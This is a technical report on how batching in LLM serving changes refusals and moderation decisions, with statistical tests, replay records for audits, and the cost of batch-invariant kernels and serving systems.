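You can test batch independence without knowing the correct label, because you only need to check whether two runs agree. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *JevBench* (Feng, November 2026) applied it to models that answer several questions about a text in one request, such as whether a comment breaks a rule and how serious the violation is. The "batch" in JevBench is this set of questions, so it tests whether an answer depends on other questions in the same request, not on other users' requests.

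JevBench changes the other questions in five ways and checks whether the model gives the same probabilities for the original question. A model passes a test if the total variation is no more than 0.05. Of 21 models, 19 passed every test. The table shows how often the other two passed.

| Change | OpenThai-SystemOne | Bespoke-Nimble-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question alone | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Reverse the order of the questions | 12.5% | 4.2% |
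| Ask the same question twice | 66.7% | 100% |
| Replace the other questions | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Change the number of questions | 100% | 58.3% |

Each model's failures reflect how it processes the questions. OpenThai-SystemOne processes them as one sequence, so an answer can depend on earlier questions but not on later ones. Adding questions at the end doesn't change the earlier answers, but a repeated question can get a different answer because the first copy is now part of the preceding text. Bespoke-Nimble-9B processes the full list before answering each question, so the order and number of questions can both change its answers. Two copies of a question get the same answer because the model processes the same list for both. In the worst case, reordering the list moved more than 90 percentage points of probability.

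The 0.05 tolerance is too loose for some safety decisions, because a smaller change can move a score across a threshold. A model that ignored the text would also pass, so Feng reports accuracy as well. JevBench sends only one request at a time to each copy of a model, so it doesn't test server batches. An operator could make similar changes to the requests in a server batch and check whether the bits or decisions stay identical.

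### A paired test for refusals

Kadadekar's protocol tests each prompt under two serving conditions, such as alone and at the batch size used in production, with everything else the same. Both runs should use the same hardware and software as the live service.

The test also includes ordinary questions as capability controls, to check whether batching affects refusals more than other answers. This comparison can detect only fairly large differences. A tester would need about 590,000 independent prompts of each kind to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a flip rate of 0.16% from one of 0.14%.

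People then review the answers whose labels changed. Two reviewers would be better than the single reviewer in Kadadekar's study, and neither should know which answer came from the batch. They should also read some pairs that the program labeled as unchanged, in case it missed real flips.

Raw agreement between reviewers can be misleading. Kadadekar's reviewer judged 27% of the candidate flips to be real. If two people each marked 27% as real at random, they would still agree on about 61% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

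κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agreed on 90% of cases, κ would be about 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Finally, the tester reruns the flipped prompts with batch-invariant kernels, both alone and in the batch. Both runs need these kernels because switching kernels can change an answer. If the flips disappear, as they did in Kadadekar's test, the standard kernels' rounding is the likely cause. If a flip remains, the tester should look for a shared scale, a difference in the cache or a server fault.

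### How many prompts a test needs

A test with no flips can still miss a rare problem. If each prompt has a probability *p* of flipping, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no flips in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To exclude a rate of 0.16% with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − 0.0016)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9984) ≈ 1,871

Dividing 3 by the rate gives a quick approximation of 1,875. If one prompt flips, the tester needs about 2,960 prompts to exclude the same rate. Kadadekar used 468 safety prompts for each model in two of the studies, and zero flips in that many prompts would exclude only rates above about 0.64%. To exclude a rate of one in a million, a tester would need about three million prompts without a flip.

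If there are flips, McNemar's test can show whether they tend to go in one direction. For the 159 flips towards refusal and 81 towards compliance in Kadadekar's 15-model study, the test statistic is

(159 − 81)² / (159 + 81) = 6,084 / 240 = 25.35

If the 240 flips were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in two million tests. The test measures only whether the flips favor one direction, so 120 flips each way would give a statistic of zero, even though batching had changed the same number of decisions.

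But these flips are not independent, because the study compared each lone run with five larger batch sizes. In the extreme case where every unstable prompt flipped in the same direction at all five sizes, there would be only about 48 independent flips. Dividing both counts by five reduces the statistic by the same factor, to about 5.1, and raises the probability to about 2%. The evidence would be weaker still if the same prompts tended to flip in several models.

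The same problem affects tests with no flips. Running 374 prompts at five batch sizes gives 1,870 comparisons, but if the five results for each prompt always agree, the test can rule out only flip rates above about 0.8%. The simplest solution is to choose one comparison per prompt in advance.

Another solution is to treat all the results for a prompt as one unit. Feng does something similar in JevBench, where many tests share a text. The method draws whole texts at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the scores. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the uncertainty range. For refusals, each draw would take a prompt with all its results across batch sizes and models.

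### Testing through an API

A customer with only API access can repeat a request and count how often the decision changes. If 100 independent calls all give the same decision, the customer can rule out a flip rate above about 3% for that request. Calls made seconds apart may reach the same server under similar load, so spreading them over several days is better.

Some services also return log probabilities, which can reveal differences too small to change a decision. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use them in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* to check whether a service has changed. They send the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. In their main tests, they do this ten times for each of two versions, average each candidate's log probability within each version, and calculate the average absolute difference between the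 versions.

Suppose two candidates average −1.20 and −2.50 in March, and −1.25 and −2.35 in April. The differences are 0.05 and 0.15, which average 0.10. To test whether this could be chance, the method repeatedly shuffles the 20 responses into two random groups and recalculates the average difference. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.10 or more, the p-value is 0.012, which suggests that the service has changed.

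Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models. On average, it gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 92% of the time. An older test, which compares the distributions of 50-token answers to 25 prompts, did so 67% of the time. Hourly checks with the new method would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the older test.

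The researchers also monitored 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year. The method doesn't distinguish new weights from new software or hardware. It also requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

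*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output tokens. The tester sends prompts for which several tokens are tied for the top score, sets the temperature as low as possible, and records which tokens appear. A token that appears for only one version suggests that the service has changed. If two tokens were equally likely and the tester made ten calls to each version, the test would give a false alarm about 0.4% of the time. Rounding can easily break a near tie, so a change in batch sizes might also trigger the alarm.

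These methods look for lasting changes and treat ordinary batch variation as noise. When Chauvin and colleagues tested theirs on open models, they mixed their prompts with random traffic so the baseline would include this noise. A customer worried about batch effects has reason to examine the noise itself. Suppose a judge model gives "yes" a log probability of −0.68 and "no" −0.71. If the gap of 0.03 typically moves by 0.05 between calls, the verdict will sometimes change even at temperature 0.

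### Records for replaying a decision

To replay a decision exactly, an operator needs records from the original run. The lists by Cankaya and Verma together include:

- the exact model weights, tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), prompt template and input
- the GPU model, and how the operator divided the AI model among GPUs
- the versions of the drivers, serving software and kernels
- the batch size at every forward pass
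- the contents of the prefix cache and the order of the requests
- the sampling settings and the state of the random-number generator.

For a moderation decision, the operator also needs the score, the threshold and the version of the policy.

The batch record can be small, because one number may be enough for a pass. If a pass mixes prompt processing for some requests with text generation for others, the operator must also record the status and length of every request in it. The server can store this once for the whole batch.

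Cankaya found that records like these can be enough to reproduce a calculation without the original type of GPU. A program running on ordinary CPUs imitated the GPU's rounding and matched all 71 million numbers checked in an attention calculation on a 4,000-token text. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models. For those models, an operator should check whether recording the batch size is enough, since the experts' workloads may also affect rounding.

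An outside auditor may want proof that the records are accurate. The operator can store a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the numbers in the model's last layer. The auditor then recalculates those numbers using the recorded batch size and compares the hashes. With batch-invariant kernels, this check can't detect a false batch size because batch size doesn't affect the numbers.

Auditors can replay a random sample of records instead of all of them. If 0.1% of the records are false, a sample of 3,200 has about a 96% chance of including at least one false record, by the same calculation as for flips.

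*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system for verifiable inference in which operators must fix the exact driver and software versions and sign a hash of each prompt and answer. The signature lets an auditor detect later changes to the text. A hash can't restore lost text, so the operator must also keep the comment itself for as long as its author can appeal.

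## Making serving independent of the batch, and what it costs

If a server computes the same result for a request, bit for bit, in every batch, an operator can replay a decision without knowing which requests ran alongside it. The main drawback is slower responses. In some 2026 tests, the slowdown fell from several times the ordinary response time to a few percent. But these methods only deal with rounding. If the content of one request can affect another's result, the operator has to change the model or its settings.

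### Fixing the order of addition

A batch-invariant kernel adds up a request's numbers in the same order at every load. In the toy abuse classifier, the kernel could always split a comment's four numbers between two processors, which would give a score of 101 in any batch. But when four comments arrive together, each processor already has complete sums to compute, so splitting them only adds work. The kernel could also keep the order fixed by never splitting a sum, but then one processor would sit idle whenever a comment ran alone. Zhao and colleagues point out that no single order is fastest at both batch sizes.

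In normalization, an invariant kernel keeps each token's list of numbers on one core, even if other cores are idle. Gond and colleagues found that one such kernel was up to 50% slower than SGLang's default, and that a simpler Python version was up to seven times slower. But normalization accounts for only a small part of the total added time. In one pass of Qwen3-235B, Zhao and colleagues found that invariant kernels added 0.20 milliseconds for normalization, 13.97 for attention, and 8.61–19.16 for each of four groups of matrix multiplications.

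For matrix multiplication, a batch-invariant kernel uses the same tile size for every batch and either avoids Split-K or applies it the same way each time. On one matrix from Llama 3.1 8B, Gond and colleagues measured a peak of 194 trillion operations per second for Thinking Machines Lab's kernel and 527 trillion for cuBLAS. The fixed order of additions doesn't explain the whole gap, because cuBLAS also uses some hardware features that the other kernel doesn't.

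DeepSeek's library, DeepGEMM, shows that much of the loss is avoidable. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its matrix multiplication matches or beats Split-K in most major cases, but gives no timings. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *DETENT* that DeepGEMM took 0.99 times as long as cuBLAS on one model and 1.02 times as long on another.

An attention kernel can split a long history independently of the batch by fixing the length of the pieces instead of their number. With pieces of 256 tokens, a history of 1,000 tokens always splits into three full pieces and one of 232. Thinking Machines Lab recommends this approach.

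DeepSeek uses two attention kernels instead. The first gives each conversation to a single core. Suppose a GPU has 114 cores and the batch has 120 conversations. After the first 114, only six remain, and 108 cores would have no work. The second kernel spreads each remaining conversation over several cores, but is designed to add the numbers in the same order as the first. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the remaining overhead of this method negligible, again without measurements.

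Operators who use AI-written kernels can also check them for invariance while the AI is writing them. Bao and colleagues added their source-code analysis and batch tests to three kernel-writing agents and reported any failures back to the agents. The share of kernels that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept 91.8% of the average speedup that the agents achieved without the checks.

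### The deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Both programs have a mode that uses one conservative kernel for each operation. Xin and colleagues list in a table what each mode fixed in the 2026 versions they ran. The table includes all-reduce, the step in which GPUs sharing a model add their partial results.

| Operation | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | never splits a history | never splits a history |
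| Matrix multiplication | Triton kernels in the linear layers | DeepGEMM |
| All-reduce | a fixed tree | a fixed tree |
| Experts | one configuration for every batch | one configuration for every batch |

vLLM's mode also refuses to run expert kernels that don't support batch invariance. Its documentation still labeled the mode a beta feature in October 2026.

Xin and colleagues tested both modes at temperature 0 by changing a request's neighbors, its row and how much of its prompt was already cached. Both modes passed every test on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. With standard settings, SGLang failed 9 of 26 tests on Llama and 5 of 26 on Qwen3, while vLLM failed 19 of 24 on Llama and 2 of 23 on Qwen3.

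SGLang's mode was less reliable with random sampling, even with fixed seeds. Answers stayed the same when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling, but changed in all 20 tests in which one other request was set to always use the top token or to sample only from the most likely tokens. One user's sampling settings could therefore affect another user's answer, which the mode is meant to prevent. An operator can avoid this by requiring the same sampling method for every request.

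Another drawback is that the mode applies to the whole batch. Gond and colleagues tested an earlier SGLang version with 11 requests, only one of which needed a reproducible answer. All 11 had to use the slower kernels, so throughput fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415, which they report as a 56% loss.

### Checking tokens after writing them

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, avoids slowing down the whole batch. It generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels but holds back the tokens for requests that need reproducible answers. After a set number of these tokens, it recalculates them together in a checking pass that always has the same shape.

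Suppose the fast kernels generate "I can't help", but the checking pass produces "can" after "I". The server releases "I can", discards the rest, and continues from there. It also replaces the stored attention values with those from the checking pass, because small differences in them could affect later tokens. The prompt needs no check, since the server processes it without mixing in other requests.

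Checking more tokens at a time is more efficient per token, but a mismatch then wastes more work. In a test with live arrivals, LLM-42 recomputed 6.81% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time, and 46.41% when it checked 256. It therefore checks short stretches from several requests in one pass, such as 32 tokens from each of eight.

With the same 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the 931 of ordinary serving. It suits a service where only a few requests, such as safety audits, need reproducible answers. But the prototype pauses every request during a check, and it can't reuse stored calculations for prompts that begin the same way. The second restriction could add a lot of computation in moderation, where every prompt may start with the same long policy.

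The method may also work less well on larger models. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 rejected 17.94% of its fast tokens on Qwen3-8B, 24.25% on Qwen3-32B and 45.41% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest that rounding changed which experts processed its tokens, but they didn't test this.

### Keeping every batch the same shape

CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, keeps most of the ordinary kernels and controls the batches they receive. It processes each prompt in its own pass, so other requests can't affect the shape of that pass. While the model generates output, CoRun pads every batch to the same size, 256 in their tests. Most standard kernels then add numbers in the same order whichever slot a request occupies. CoRun turns off attention splitting during generation, because the split would still depend on the other requests.

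vLLM's batch-invariant mode raised the time for one generation step with 32 requests from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds, while CoRun took 32.6. Across three large models, CoRun had 15–324% higher throughput than vLLM's mode.

CoRun works best on a busy server, where real requests fill most of the slots. With only one active request, it was slower than vLLM's invariant mode once the padded size exceeded 64. Processing prompts one at a time also adds more overhead when prompts and answers are short. CoRun would probably be a poor fit for a judge model that gives one-word verdicts on brief comments, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test moderation.

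### Fixing the choice of kernel

Many fast kernels give the same result in any batch once their settings are fixed, but the serving program normally chooses those settings according to the batch. Detent, from Xin and colleagues, analyzes the code that makes this choice and finds the smallest set of values it needs to hold constant. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it fixes nine values: three for attention, three for all-reduce and three for the experts. For example, the serving program normally takes its expert settings from the table row nearest to the batch's token count, but Detent makes it use the same row every time.

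It is hard to predict from the source code whether such a choice affects rounding. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, all 18 expert configurations gave identical bits, so choosing between them would not have changed any answers on that system. But on another model, two tile widths for attention gave different values for 31 of 32 log probabilities.

Detent's developers also ran 1,319 school math problems through Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of load. With standard serving settings, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With Detent, the text was identical at the two heavier loads. It could differ at the lightest load, because the developers had tuned Detent separately for that load and those settings split the attention computation differently.

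An operator who switches settings as traffic changes can therefore bring back the dependence on load. Keeping the same settings avoids this but may be slow if the traffic changes a lot. In the worst case, long documents took 4.17 times as long to process with settings tuned for short chats as with settings tuned for those documents.

### Comparing the costs

The published figures come from different models, hardware and software versions, so they don't give a direct ranking.

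| Method | Test conditions | Compared with ordinary serving | Compared with a built-in deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 PCIe, SGLang 0.5.3rc0 | 3% higher median response time when 2% of requests need reproducible answers | up to 48% more throughput when 10% need them |
| CoRun | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3, vLLM 0.25.0 | 32.6 ms against 19.4 ms in one writing step | 15–324% more throughput |
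| Detent | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s, vLLM 0.26.0 and a 2026 SGLang version | 1.04–1.17 times the time per token | the built-in modes took 1.67–10.3 times the ordinary time |
| DeepSeek-V4 kernels | DeepSeek's own system | "minimal" cost, with no measurements | no comparison |

The 56% loss probably overstates how much SGLang's mode slows serving now. Xin and colleagues found that the mode ran 1.76 times as fast on their newer version as on the older one. With Llama 3.1 8B and ordinary chats, it raised the median response time by 39–49%. Gond and colleagues had found that it more than doubled the median under a similar load, on a slightly different GPU.

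The largest gaps in the 1.67–10.3 range also need careful interpretation, because they come from tests in which requests arrived faster than the slower modes could handle them and the queue kept growing. When Xin and colleagues kept the load on each system below that system's maximum, the built-in modes still took 2.0–2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases they report.

Two papers compare their systems directly with LLM-42. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 could come close to the throughput of their system, CoRun, and occasionally exceed it, when few requests needed reproducible answers. When all requests needed them, LLM-42 was slower than both CoRun and vLLM's invariant mode.

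Detent's developers compared it with LLM-42 on one H100. Detent made every request reproducible and raised the median response time by 3.5–5.1%. LLM-42's median was 15–20% higher than Detent's when 2% of requests needed reproducible answers, and four to five times as high when all of them did. For long documents processed offline, LLM-42 had slightly higher throughput than Detent if no more than 20% of requests needed checking.

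Detent's developers had to move LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang for this test. Their planned check of their copy's offline speed failed. After seeing the data, they replaced the check because it depended on the speed of SGLang's own mode. Under the new check, their copy reached 98.7% of the original's throughput. Replacing the check was reasonable, but an independent comparison would be more convincing.

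For small classifiers, the slowdown can be modest even with simple invariant kernels. Kasa and colleagues found that single texts took almost no extra time and large batches took 1.3–1.5 times as long as usual.

### Removing links between requests

Invariant kernels can't remove an effect that would exist even in exact arithmetic. In the earlier example of a dropped token, the result falls from 1.75 to 1.25 when other users' tokens fill the dropped token's first expert. A computer can store these numbers exactly, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. A server with invariant kernels would therefore still return 1.75 in one batch and 1.25 in another.

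CoRun and Detent wouldn't solve this either, because their guarantees assume that each request's result depends mathematically only on its own input. Padding would keep the number of places constant, but other users' tokens could still take them. In LLM-42, requests that share a checking pass could also compete for places, so the check itself might give different answers.

Each cause of batch dependence needs its own remedy:

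| Cause | Remedy | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Load changes the order of addition | Invariant kernels, fixed batch shapes or fixed kernel settings | Slower serving |
| Batch normalization uses live statistics | Statistics stored during training | No correction for new kinds of data, such as foggy images |
| The batch shares one quantization scale | A fixed scale, or a separate scale for each token | A fixed scale cuts off unusually large values |
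| Experts run out of places | Room for every assigned token | More memory, or longer waits for busy experts |
| Experts select tokens from the whole batch | Selection within each request, or tokens that choose their own experts | Changes the model's routing and may need retraining |
| Requests share experts to save time | Ordinary routing for each token | Loses the time saved |
| Padding shifts learned positions | Numbering that counts only real tokens | The model needs training with the same numbering |
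| The model reads padding as text | A correct mask | Little or none |

The operator sets a fixed quantization scale by running sample data before deployment. If the scale is 0.01, an 8-bit integer can represent values up to 1.27, so the software would store an activation of 2 as 1.27. The sample data should therefore resemble real requests. Some uses of FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, also make results depend on the batch. Xin and colleagues warn that a single dynamic FP8 scale for a whole array of activations is shared across the batch, and they recommend fixed scales or one scale per token.

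Numbering only the real tokens can make serving faster as well as more consistent. In tests by Kasa and colleagues, it let the server pad each batch only to its longest text, which cut padded tokens to about a quarter and raised throughput 2.0–2.5 times. But switching an existing model to the new numbering without retraining lowered accuracy by as much as 9.88 percentage points. When the researchers used the new numbering in both training and serving, average accuracy was within about a third of a percentage point of the old method's.

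An operator may need several remedies at once. A mixture-of-experts model with a cap on tokens per expert and a quantization scale shared across the batch would need changes to both, plus batch-invariant kernels or another way to control rounding.

### Recomputing close decisions

For a classifier, recomputing only the decisions that rounding might change can take less compute. The server first labels every text in ordinary batches. It then reruns the texts with small margins under fixed reference conditions and uses the second result.

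Kasa and colleagues tested this on one GPT-2 classifier for movie reviews. The fast runs used bf16 and batches of 32, while the reference runs used full precision and processed one text at a time. They chose the margin cutoff on 547 texts and tested it on another 1,274. They recomputed about 286 of these texts (22.45%) and caught all 44 labels that differed from the reference.

This result is promising, but the test was small. If each flip had the same independent chance of being missed, catching all 44 would rule out only miss rates above about 6.6%. The first set of texts also contained fewer flips than planned, so the cutoff may not work as well on other data.

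The rule for choosing which texts to recompute has to match the operator's decision. For a fixed threshold of 0.8, the researchers recomputed texts whose scores were close to 0.8 instead of those with a small gap between labels. This covered only 4% of texts but missed 3 of 21 changed decisions.

The total computing time depends on how long the reference runs take. If running a text alone at full precision took ten times as much computing time as running it in a batch, recomputing 22.45% of texts would make the whole job take about 3.2 times as much computing time.

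Recomputation also gives a weaker guarantee than invariant kernels. The scores that the server doesn't recompute can still vary with the batch, and so can the choice of which texts to recompute. Labels are independent of rounding only if the cutoff is wide enough to catch every label that rounding could flip. The method also works poorly when padding shifts positions, because that can change even confident labels.

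*MarginGate* (2026) applies the idea to generated text. It accepts a token at once if the top choice has a clear lead, and otherwise uses a slower, deterministic calculation for that step. In its tests, near ties helped predict when the batch would change the choice. With Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 1.25 tokens, including the winner, scored within 1 of the top at steps where the batch didn't change the choice, compared with 2.66 at steps where it did.

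### Consistent but wrong decisions

A batch-invariant server can still make the same mistake every time. In the toy classifier, the exact score is 101.2, so the comment should be flagged. A kernel that never splits the sum is batch-invariant, but it would always return 100 and miss the comment. It is less accurate on this comment than the ordinary kernel, which gets the right answer when the comment runs alone.

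For example, in the math test by Xin and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave the same text at every load in SGLang's deterministic mode. It answered 93.63% of the 1,319 problems correctly, so it got the same 84 wrong every time. With standard settings, accuracy was almost the same, at 93.71–94.01%, but some individual answers changed.

Switching to invariant kernels can also cause a one-time change in some decisions, because the kernels' fixed order of operations may differ from the one the server used before. In one bf16 test by Kasa and colleagues, the switch changed 2 of 64 labels at the same batch size. An operator who switches should rerun the safety tests and check that the old thresholds still work. In Kadadekar's refusal test, invariant kernels removed every batch-related label change, but some answers still received the lowest safety score.

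Consistency makes mistakes easier to study. If a moderation system always removes a harmless comment, an engineer can reproduce the error, change the model or threshold, and confirm that the change worked. But the comment's author can't get it approved by resubmitting it.
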